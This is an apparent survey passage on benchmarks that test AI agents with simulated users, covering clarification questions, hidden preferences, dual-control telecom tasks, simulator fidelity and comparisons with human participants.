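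Scores also depend on which tasks are counted. The *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL, a Princeton University leaderboard, lists 24 of the original airline test's 50 tasks as having known faults. According to Princeton HAL's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on all 50 tasks and 71.8% on the 26 without known faults. On that page, Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest score on those 26 tasks, at 82.1%.

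The newest models may be missing from the banking ranking because Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its main index in September 2026. It replaced the test with AutomationBench-AA, which has 657 private tasks in simulated business applications. The company reasonably wanted a broader range of work and more tasks that developers couldn't train on, but the new test, as described, has no customer for the agent to talk to.

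## Experiments with absent users, unclear requests and hidden preferences

An agent that fails a banking task may have misunderstood the customer or failed to find the information it needed in the bank's documents, and the score doesn't show which. Researchers can separate these causes by keeping the task fixed and changing only the user's part.

### A phone that only the customer can touch

In the original τ-bench, the simulated customer can only talk, so the agent has to take every action. In technical support, however, the caller has the broken phone and the agent can't see it. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the simulated customer her own tools, an arrangement called dual control. In its telecom tasks, the agent has 13 tools for working with the phone company's records, and the customer has 30 for operating a simulated phone. For example, the agent can enable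 roaming on her account, but only she can check the status bar or turn off airplane mode.

The state of the task now includes two databases and the history *h* of everything that has happened:

s = (s_agent, s_phone, h)

The agent and the customer can both change the state with tool calls, but each sees only the results of its own calls and the other's messages. If the customer reports that her mobile data isn't working, the agent has to ask her to look at the phone, interpret her answer and tell her what to try next.

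A program builds the tasks by combining small faults. Each fault comes with a function that causes it, the calls that repair it and a check on the result. For example, the program switches on airplane mode, the customer can switch it off, and the check is whether her phone has service. The faults are sorted into 15 groups, and the program takes at most one from each group so that incompatible faults never occur together. It then runs the repairs to confirm that they pass every check and that the task stays unsolved until the last repair. This produced 2,285 tasks, and the researchers selected 114 of them.

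An attempt succeeds if the final state passes the checks, so the agent can find the faults in any order and take a few unnecessary steps. However, an unwanted change isn't penalized unless somebody wrote a check for it. The airline test, by contrast, requires the whole database to match the answer key.

Barres and colleagues ran the telecom tasks under three conditions:

| Condition | Who operates the phone | What the agent gets |
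| --- | --- | --- |
| No user | The agent | A ticket describing the problem and what counts as success |
| Default | The simulated customer | The customer's messages |
| Plan supplied | The simulated customer | Her messages and the full list of correct calls, including hers |

In the default condition, which includes a user, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks, 18 percentage points less than when it worked alone. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 42%, a drop of 25 points. Its lead over GPT-4.1 was therefore about 15 points without a user but only about 8 with one, so a developer who tested the models only without a user would have overestimated the difference.

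Both models did better when given the plan than in the default condition, and o4-mini gained more. Working out the repair was therefore a substantial part of the difficulty, even with a customer present. Long repairs were hard in every case. On tasks that needed more than seven actions, success in the default condition fell almost to zero, and the advantage of working alone shrank.

Barres and colleagues attribute the drop to communication and coordination. That seems mostly right, but the two conditions differ in other ways. The ticket states what counts as success, which a caller may not explain as clearly. The simulated customer also makes mistakes, and annotators who read 50 telecom conversations found three in which these were serious enough to prevent success. If that rate is typical, such mistakes could account for up to six percentage points of the drop.

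The experiment used two models from spring 2025. By May 2026, the leading models scored above 80% on the telecom tasks, so the gap for them can't be more than 20 points and may be much smaller.

The gap doesn't measure uncertainty about what the customer wants, because every caller in these tasks wants her phone to work and the agent knows this from her first message. The agent lacks information about the phone and can't operate it directly. It could become excellent at talking people through repairs without getting better at finding out which of two acceptable flights somebody would prefer.

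### Software requests with the details removed

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, changed what the agent knows about the request and kept the tools the same. They started with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in open-source Python projects. The agent edits the project's code and can run it in a sandbox, and the project's tests determine whether the repair works.

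GPT-4o wrote a shortened version of each report that kept the technical terms but left out much of the detail, such as error messages and code samples. Each agent then worked under three conditions. In Full, it received the original report. In Hidden, it received the shortened report and couldn't ask about it. In Interaction, it received the shortened report and had to question a user simulated by GPT-4o, who had the original. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, and told the agent when it didn't have the answer to a question.

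Every model scored higher when it could ask questions, by up to 74% relative to its score in the Hidden condition. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full score, while DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 70B reached 59% and 54% of theirs. A short conversation can recover most of the performance lost to a vague request if the agent uses the answers well. However, Claude Sonnet 4 took more steps per task with the conversation than without it, about 75 compared with 65.

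Because the agents had to ask questions, this experiment measures how much the answers helped them, but not whether they would have noticed that they needed answers. To test that, the researchers made questions optional and gave each agent either the original or the shortened report. They also varied the encouragement, from telling the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear to telling it that asking was critical to success.

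| Model | Encouragement | Asked about incomplete reports | Asked about complete reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Weak | 56% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Weak | 19% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Strong | 90% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Weak | 43% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Weak | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Strong | 0% | 0% |

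An ideal agent would score 100% in the third column and 0% in the last. Llama asked about both kinds of report equally often, so there is no sign that it could tell them apart. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, though it used the answers well when the researchers forced it to ask. Under weak encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 asked about little more than half of the incomplete reports, so in practice it would have missed a good part of the benefit measured in the first experiment.

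These rates count only questions from the first three turns, so an agent that explored the code for longer before asking would count as not having asked. This could penalize a sensible strategy. In the experiment with compulsory questions, the Claude Sonnet models tended to look through the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked an average of four questions and learned almost as much as Qwen 3 Coder did with six, as measured by comparing the agent's information before and after the conversation. Llama asked fewer than three, often very general ones, such as whether any workarounds existed.

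Parts of the experiment's design probably exaggerate the value of asking. People who write incomplete reports usually still paste in an error message or a few lines of code, and GPT-4o removed those. The simulated user was also patient, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may be less cooperative. On the other hand, an agent may have seen the original reports or their solutions in training, which would make the Hidden condition too easy and understate the value of asking. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled the gaps correctly, apparently using information from training.

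In *Ambig-SWE*, the missing details were all facts that the user knew but hadn't said. The original report contains these facts, and the tests used to judge the repair stay the same whatever the agent tells the user. This makes it a clean experiment on whether agents notice and fill gaps in a request, but it leaves out cases where a developer has to choose between a quick fix and a cleaner redesign.

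### UserBench: a traveller who only hints

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a travel-planning benchmark in which the main difficulty is finding out the traveller's preferences. Each task covers two to four parts of a trip, such as a flight and a hotel. The traveller starts by giving basic details like her destination and dates, and says that she wants the cheapest options that suit her. She has several other preferences for each part of the trip, but she only hints at them, either when the agent asks about the right subject or after three turns without progress. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight might say that she keeps a tight schedule.

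The search tools return options that GPT-4o wrote in advance. Each part of the trip has 18 options, of which three satisfy all of the user's preferences, ten break at least one, and five are irrelevant or absurd, such as a flight that takes 1,000 hours. The agent scores 1.0 for the cheapest suitable option, 0.8 for either of the other two and 0 for anything else. Its score for the task is the average over the parts of the trip.

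In one task, Qwen3-32B had to find a hotel in San Francisco. It began by asking about the hotel, the rental car and the restaurant at once, and the simulated traveller replied that the question was too vague. When it asked again with concrete examples, she said she found it reassuring to know her car was well taken care of. The agent correctly inferred that she wanted parking. It searched, showed her three hotels and learned from her comments that a rating of about 7 was fine and that she liked the flexibility of a particular double room. It chose the hotel with that room for $1,390, although another hotel with parking cost $110 less, and scored 1.0.

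That was one of the better conversations. Usually, the agents learned less than a third of the traveller's preferences before choosing:

| Model | Score with one choice | Preferences learned | Score with several choices | Preferences learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 27% | 0.71 | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 30% | 0.67 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.31 | 34% | 0.61 | 42% |

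In the version with several choices, the agent can recommend more than one option for each part of the trip and is scored on the best one. GPT-4o more than doubled its score this way by covering more of the options, while learning about half as much about the traveller. Claude Sonnet 4 learned the most in both versions but had the lowest score of the three, so an agent also has to apply what it learns.

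Guessing alone does fairly well here. An agent that ignored the traveller, discarded the five absurd options and picked one of the other 13 at random would average

(1.0 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 13 = 0.20

With one choice, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.210 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.206. The comparison is rough because some agents may have lost points by running out of turns, but it suggests that these models gained very little from their conversations.

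The most common failure was recommending something too early. In one task set in Austin, DeepSeek-V3 asked only how many people were travelling, then chose the wrong apartment and the wrong car. Giving agents more turns didn't reliably help, because they often used the extra turns for repetitive or irrelevant talk.

However, the benchmark probably understates how well the agents could learn a user's preferences. Its rules treat "Do you have any preferences for the car?" as too vague to answer, but allow a question about which exact car model the traveller likes. Most real travellers would answer the general question, and many would find it less tiresome than a long list of specific ones. The low rates of learned preferences are therefore partly due to an unrealistic rule for the simulated traveller. The models tested also date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about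 current agents.

### CAR-bench: when a question counts as a mistake

In UserBench, the only penalty for a needless question is the turn it uses up. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) makes needless questions a cause of failure, which suits its setting because the assistant talks to someone who is driving. A language model plays the driver. The assistant has 19 policies to follow and 58 sandboxed tools, including ones for navigation, climate control and email.

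The original benchmark has 100 ordinary tasks, 90 tasks from which the researchers removed a tool or information the assistant needs, and 50 tasks with an ambiguous request. The public set has since grown to 254 tasks, according to *Policy as Code* (2026), which describes an entry in a competition based on the benchmark.

One driver says, "Turn on the fan," without saying which of its several levels she wants. The assistant must first try to determine the level from the policies, her stored preferences, default settings and the state of the car. If more than one option is still possible, it must ask. GPT-5 looked up her preferences, found none and set the fan to level 1 instead of asking, so it failed. Another driver asks the assistant to close the window when only one is open. An assistant that asked her which window she meant would also fail.

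To pass, the assistant has to leave the car in the right state, avoid any wrong state along the way, make the necessary lookups and comply with the policies. Undoing a mistake doesn't help, because an unexpected movement of a window or a seat could already have distracted the driver. The main measure is pass^3:

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Missing tool or information | Ambiguous requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
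| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 48% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 57% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 52% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 60% | 36% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was easily the best at ordinary tasks. It was also the best at ambiguous requests, but led GPT-5.2 by only two tasks out of 50. GPT-5 solved 68% of the ambiguous tasks at least once in three attempts, so it could often do the right thing but did so inconsistently.

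Kirmayr and colleagues found that about 90% of GPT-5's failures on the ambiguous tasks it solved unreliably came from acting too early. This includes guessing, as with the fan, or questioning the driver before checking the information already available in the car. They think that models put completing the request ahead of following the rules. GPT-5 also did not always check the weather before opening the sunroof, although a policy requires it to.

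A newer result suggests that the problem has persisted. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) reports competition scores from August 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8 with added software that checked its drafts before they reached the driver. On a hidden set of 30 tasks, the system reached a pass^3 of 53.3%, compared with 50.0% for the organisers' baseline, a difference of one task. Of the ten tasks with ambiguous requests, it solved eight at least once and four every time. These results show no sign of a large improvement, though ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate and the hidden set may be harder than the public one.

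In the fan task, the benchmark also departs from the theory of when to ask, under which an assistant weighs the benefit of an answer against the burden of asking. A fan at the wrong level is a very small problem, and the driver can fix it by saying "higher". Asking her to choose a level could easily bother her more than a wrong guess. The benchmark still requires the question because its policy forbids the assistant from choosing between options that are all still possible.

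The policy is easier to justify for an email to the wrong person or a change of destination. But the benchmark counts both kinds of mistake the same way, and the driver is instructed not to correct a wrong action that she didn't ask for. A score on these tasks shows how reliably an assistant follows a strict rule about asking, but is weaker evidence that it asks when drivers would want it to.

### WildToolBench and what people leave out

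Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, studied a large collection of logs of real conversations and found that users combine several simple requests in one message, leave out things they said earlier, and switch freely between giving tasks, asking follow-up questions and chatting. They had language models write new dialogues with these features, using samples from the logs as a guide, and people checked and annotated the results. The benchmark, WildToolBench, has 256 dialogues with four tasks each.

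A typical task combines running a search, investigating something using the search results, and making a slide that doesn't depend on either. The agent can make these calls in five orders, some with two calls at once. The scoring program accepts any valid order and separately records whether the agent used the fewest steps. Other tasks require the agent to ask for missing details or to answer without using a tool. The main score is the share of dialogues in which the agent gets all four tasks right.

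None of the 57 models got above 15%. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | One call needed | Several calls needed | Question needed | No tool needed | Whole dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 57% | 40% | 52% | 95% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 44% | 42% | 80% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 42% | 39% | 78% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 34% | 32% | 84% | 5.9% |

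The very low scores in the last column come mainly from requiring a model to get all four tasks in a dialogue right. Gemini 2.0 Thinking got 61% of the individual tasks right. If its successes were independent, it would get all four right about 14% of the time (0.61⁴), which is almost exactly its actual score. The same calculation gives 6% for GPT-5. The success rates on individual tasks are therefore more informative.

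Those rates still show a real weakness. When the right response was to ask a question, most models often called a tool instead. They also did worse as the dialogue went on. Gemini 2.0 Thinking got 78% of first tasks right but only 50% of fourth tasks, which depend more on what the user said before. All the models had particular trouble when the missing information was more than two turns back.

The most common errors overall were choosing the wrong tool, acting without the necessary information, and making redundant calls, though the mix varied considerably between models. Redundant calls made up 32% of the errors by GPT-5, which scored below GPT-4o, an older and generally weaker model. Some of those calls may have been harmless extra checks that the annotators hadn't expected. A user wouldn't mind an extra weather lookup, but the agent can fail the whole dialogue because of it.

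The "shifting instructions" in this benchmark are changes in the type of request. For example, a user might follow a task with a casual remark and then an incomplete request. The agent has to notice that each message needs a different kind of response, but it doesn't have to deal with a user who changes their mind. Because the dialogues follow a script, a helpful suggestion from the agent can't change the course of the conversation. The models are again mostly from 2025 or earlier.

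### Can the user change her mind?

A benchmark with hidden preferences tests preference negotiation only if the user can revise her request and the scoring accepts the revision. None of the benchmarks described so far in this section meets both conditions.

UserBench comes closest in appearance, but the researchers fixed the traveller's preferences and labelled the best hotel before the conversation began. Seeing the hotels in San Francisco only prompted her to reveal what she already wanted, and her comments changed the agent's choice. In CAR-bench, a rule set in advance determines one driver's choice, as it did for Mei Davis and her water bottle. The driver wants a charging station with a fast charger if there is one, and otherwise the first station on the list.

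*T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) goes a little further by allowing the simulated customer to update her preferences during the conversation. It covers bookings for flights, hotels, restaurants, cruises and other services. To pass, though, the agent must still make every tool call in a fixed reference list, with the same details and results. If a customer saw the fares and switched to a flight that wasn't on the list, an agent that followed her new wishes would fail. The open model Gemma 4 31B had the best pass^3, at 41%, compared with 34% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21% for GPT-5.4. These scores can't show how well the agents handle a change of mind, because the scoring gives no credit for it.

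Suppose the seven o'clock flight that tempted the passenger costs $90, and a flight after nine, as she requested, costs $180. An agent that booked the seven o'clock flight would score 0 under UserBench's rules because the flight breaks a preference, even if she was pleased with the price.

A different scoring rule could account for her preference. Suppose that getting up early bothers her about as much as losing $60. The early flight then costs her the equivalent of $150, so it is the better choice by $30. The test program could hide the $60 figure from both the agent and the language model playing the passenger, and use it only to compare flights that the agent has shown her. The model would start with a firm request for a departure after nine. The program would tell it that she prefers the cheap flight only after the agent had offered that flight. The agent's score could then depend on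 how good the final flight was for her, instead of whether it met her original request.

The simulated traveller in the study by Zhang and colleagues worked similarly. Scoring like this would fairly test trade-offs that a user settles only after seeing the options. It would still leave out people whose values shift during the conversation, since the $60 never changes. Testing those cases seems to require a real person, or at least asking someone afterwards whether she was happy with the result.

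### How often agents stop to ask at work

Benchmarks can show whether an agent asks for clarification in situations that researchers designed, but not how often such situations arise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some evidence from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

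This is quite different from *Ambig-SWE*, where models almost never asked unless the researchers encouraged them to. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Claude Code is a finished product with its own instructions and features, including a planning mode, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. A model's behaviour in a bare test environment may therefore be a poor guide to how often a product built on it will ask.

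Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons why work stopped. These were the most common ones:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
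| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude Code stopped to offer the user a choice almost three times as often as it stopped to clarify a vague request, which accounted for 13% of its stops. When it offers a choice, it has already worked out some of the options, and the user decides which she prefers. This begins a negotiation over preferences. *Ambig-SWE* tests whether agents clarify vague requests, and its tests of the finished code would give no credit for a well-chosen set of alternatives. If programming is any guide, benchmark designers have concentrated on the less common reason for consulting a user.

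Changes of requirements account for only 5% of the interruptions, but people probably change their minds more often than that. The figure excludes users who wait for Claude Code to finish before asking for something different, because they haven't interrupted it. It also excludes users who revise their plans in reply to a choice the agent offered.

The study can't show whether Claude Code asked at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't read the conversations and relied on Claude's classifications. The data also cover only one product, used mostly by programmers, in late 2025 and early 2026. Someone planning a holiday might want to be consulted much more often, or might prefer to leave most decisions to the agent.

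People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. The share of sessions in which users automatically approved every action also rose, from about 20% among newer users to over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Many experienced users seem to have preferred to watch the work and step in rather than answer questions beforehand. This is reasonable when mistakes are easy to undo, as they often are in code, but CAR-bench excludes it by telling the driver not to correct the assistant.

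## Simulated users compared with their instructions, with people and with real buyers

The simulated driver in CAR-bench may ignore that instruction, and no real driver receives it. Researchers have measured both how well simulated users follow their instructions and how closely they resemble people. A simulator can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Two counts of the same customers' mistakes

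The early evidence on τ-bench's simulated customers looks contradictory. Yao and colleagues read one conversation for each of the 115 shop tasks and traced only four failures (about 3.5% of the conversations) to the customer's side. A year later, Barres and colleagues reported that simulated customers made errors in 40% of the shop conversations they checked.

The two teams counted different things. Yao and colleagues looked for the causes of failures, so a slip by the customer counted only if it made the agent fail. Even those four came from badly written instructions more than from the simulator. Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each conversation, including the successful ones. The annotators marked anything the customer said or did that broke its instructions, misused a tool or didn't follow naturally from the conversation. They then separated the harmless errors from those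 that made success impossible:

| Test | Conversations | Any customer error | Error that prevented success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Shop | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

The figure comparable to 3.5% is therefore 12%, not 40%. It is still higher, but it is based on six conversations, and the teams used different models to simulate the customer.

If 12% is typical, even a perfect agent could score only about 88% on the shop tasks with that simulator. Leading agents now score above 80% on the older tests, so the simulated customer's mistakes could cause a good part of their remaining failures, unless newer simulators make fewer mistakes.

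Barres and colleagues attribute the simulated customer's lower error rate in telecom to its tools, which let it report what the phone shows instead of inventing an answer.

### Seven customers for one agent

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested how much an agent's score depends on which model simulates the user. Seven models each played the customer once in each of 375 airline, shop, telecom and banking tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout.

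They also scored how well the simulated customers followed their instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 turned each customer's private instructions into four to eight rules, such as waiting for the agent to ask before giving a detail. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the rules, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the customer. A conversation counts as faithful only if the customer kept every rule, which is demanding because tasks have 5.7 rules on average. A customer that kept each rule 97% of the time would be faithful in only about 84% of conversations, if its errors were independent.

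| Simulated customer | Agent's mean reward | Faithful conversations | Cost of the customer per conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.796 | 86.4% | $0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.784 | 77.8% | $0.184 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 61.2% | $0.025 |
| Gemma 31B | 0.737 | 84.5% | $0.018 |
| Gemma 26B | 0.720 | 75.9% | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.720 | 75.2% | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.644 | 59.9% | $0.014 |

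The same agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which model played the customer. About half of that range comes from GPT-5.4 mini. The other six customers are within 0.08 of each other, which is still more than the gap between many neighbouring agents on a leaderboard. The range was widest in the shop, from 0.588 to 0.886, and narrowest in banking, where the agent did poorly with every customer.

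A simulated customer that breaks its rules doesn't always make the agent's job harder. When playing the customer, Qwen3.6-35B broke its rules far more often than Gemma 31B did, yet the agent scored higher with Qwen. Overall, the customer had broken at least one rule in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

### Customers who say too much

The most common violation was giving information before the agent asked for it. The graders found 480 cases of this and 134 in which the customer strayed from its goal, for example by stopping too soon or accepting a result that its instructions ruled out. Straying from the goal lowered the agent's success rate by about 52 percentage points. Early disclosure lowered it by about 4 points on average but raised it slightly in the median comparison.

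Early disclosure has so little effect because the reward depends mainly on how the task ends. In one telecom conversation, the customer opened by giving a name and phone number. An agent that had to ask for them would have found the same account and made the same repair, leaving the same final data. But if a customer gives up halfway, the phone stays broken, and the scoring program detects that.

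However, the task was also meant to test whether the agent knows what to ask. If the customer volunteers the phone number, an agent that would never have asked for it gets the same reward as one that would. Among successful conversations, the agent made an average of 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the customer said too much. These differences are small for a single conversation, but they matter more if a developer trains an agent on many thousands of such conversations, because the agent gets less practice at finding things out and still earns the same reward.

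Many callers volunteer their name and number, so it is realistic for a simulated customer to do so. The fidelity score measures whether the customer follows the benchmark's rules, which Jain and Sandhu distinguish from resembling a person. Some of the other violations would be faults by any standard. For instance, Gemma 26B said it was turning off airplane mode but never called the function, so airplane mode stayed on.

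The scores may also be slightly too high. In telecom, the researchers could check the log for actions that the customer was supposed to take. At least one was missing in 54 of 658 conversations, and in 23 of those the grader had passed every rule.

### People in the customer's place

Zhou and colleagues compared simulators with people on τ-bench's original airline and retail tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. First, 451 American participants played the customers in three groups, each covering all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers.

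The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues describe the simulators as an "easy mode" and point to differences in how the customers wrote:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
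| Include a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When a person played the customer, the conversation took eight turns. The person replied with just a name and postcode, the agent's first attempt to find the account failed, and the person wasn't sure which order it was when the agent asked. When GPT-4o played the customer, it answered in full sentences and the conversation took three turns.

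Simulators also pushed back less than people did. In an airline task, a person who saw the wrong reservation replied "Wrong reservation", then repeated it. When GPT-4o played the user and the agent told it that a reservation didn't match the trip it had described, it apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway. The researchers picked these conversations to illustrate the differences, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

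To summarise the comparison, Zhou and colleagues average six scores from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour, one covers how closely the agent's success rates match those with people, and one covers ratings of the agent. For a behaviour that occurs at rate *m* in the simulator and *h* in people, the score is

100 × 2 × min(m, h) / (m + h)

GPT-4o scored about 7 for short messages and 48 for politeness. On the overall index, groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

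The index compares average rates, so a simulator could score well by making every customer behave like the average person. Some real customers are curt and others are chatty, and an agent has to serve both. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) addresses this by grouping users with similar behaviour and comparing how real and simulated users are spread across the groups.

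Four of the 31 simulators were specially trained to behave like users or sound human, and the agent did worse with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble with complicated instructions. One simulator, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the customer-service agent. But the survey of simulators by Li and colleagues cites researchers who interpreted lower scores with similar models as a sign of realism, because such simulators expose weaknesses that cooperative ones hide. Both explanations are plausible, so a low agent score alone doesn't show that a simulator is lifelike.

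### Asking for a more difficult customer

Zhou and colleagues tried to make the simulator behave more like a person, using GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks. In a new prompt, they told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration when the agent made mistakes.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
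| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Uncertain messages | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Emotional messages | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

The simulator became less polite and spread its information out more, as intended. But it became too uncertain, and it expressed less emotion even though the prompt had asked for frustration. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This result comes from one prompt and one model, so it doesn't rule out a better prompt, but it does show that a designer who corrects one habit has to check the others again.

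Simulators can also be trained on real conversations. In *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026), Li, Chang and colleagues built one from about 72,000 recorded sales calls for financial products. They report that its speech was shorter and more natural than that of the general-purpose models they compared it with. But a program chooses the subject of the simulator's next question at random, weighted by how often real callers moved from one subject to another. The simulator may therefore sound like a caller considering a loan but not actually weigh whether to take one.

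### A success that scored zero

Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had completed the task. They judged it successful in 70.6% of the conversations that received a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that received a reward of 1. Participants were therefore about as likely to report success after a reward of 0 as after a reward of 1, and their ratings of the agent's efficiency and overall performance hardly differed either.

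This doesn't mean that the scoring program was wrong 70.6% of the time. Participants could see some of the agent's tool activity, but they didn't have the correct answer, and a customer may be satisfied without noticing that the agent ordered the wrong version of a lamp. An agent that correctly refuses a forbidden request gets a reward of 1, but the customer may reasonably say that the task failed. Participants could choose an answer for this situation, and 81% of the conversations for which they chose it had received full reward. Faults in τ-bench's answer key also account for some of the disagreement.

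A simulated customer's opinion isn't a good substitute for a person's. On the same survey, GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did on how human it seemed and on willingness to use it again, but was slightly less likely to mark the task as successful.

### Hard tasks that people found easier

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. Changing the model that played the customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the agent's success rate across all 115 shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

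For the human study, the researchers chose 18 shop tasks of varying difficulty. They ran every shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, grouped the tasks by success rate, and took three from each of the six levels from 0% to 100%. Each participant attempted four of the 18 tasks.

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of its conversations with American participants, not far below the simulated average of 50%. But the close averages hide large errors in both directions. On the three tasks where the agent had failed every simulated run, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On the three where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it managed only 39.0% with people. To keep such errors from cancelling out, Seshadri and colleagues calculate

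error = Σ w_i |h_i − s_i|

where *h_i* and *s_i* are the success rates with people and with the simulator at difficulty level *i*, and *w_i* is that level's share of the human conversations. For the American participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points.

The simulated users understated success on the hardest tasks and overstated it on the moderate ones, so they weren't simply easier to deal with than people. Some of the understatement probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so a few of the "0%" tasks would probably have gone better in a second set of simulated runs. The same effect can't easily explain why agents did worse with people on the moderate tasks, where they had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. The simulated average across all shop tasks was about 68%, so a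 second set of simulated runs would, if anything, have raised the success rate on those tasks.

The difficulty levels were also sensitive to small changes. When the researchers told the simulated customer to use polite expressions sparingly, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. The simulator then matched some groups of participants better and others worse. Giving it an Indian name and home city brought it closer to the Indian participants, but the equivalent change for Kenya made the match worse.

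### When a participant departs from the script

People playing a customer can depart from their instructions, whereas real customers have none to follow. In one of the moderate tasks, the customer wants to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one. The instructions say to choose the most expensive option, on the grounds that price reflects quality. A participant who found that silly and picked a cheaper board would cause the agent to fail, although a real customer with the same taste would be happy with that board.

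Mistakes on the customer's side turn out to be common. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and decided who was responsible:

| Responsible for the failure | Simulated customers | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulations may hide the difficulties real users cause, such as ambiguity and misunderstanding. That is partly right, because real customers misread questions and forget details. But the table also weakens the case that people are harder to serve. If these shares apply to all the failures on the 18 tasks, we can roughly estimate the agent's success rate excluding conversations that failed because of the customer alone. It is about 69% with American participants and about 63% with simulated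 customers.

Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the part properly. But in a sample of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that one of the researchers had judged good. It may tend to reject the more unusual participants, whom a simulator is least likely to resemble.

### Dialect and age

Seshadri and colleagues found a large difference between two groups of Americans: White participants who mostly speak Standard American English, and Black participants who mostly speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE). These are the agent's success rates:

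| Age | Standard American English | AAVE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% |

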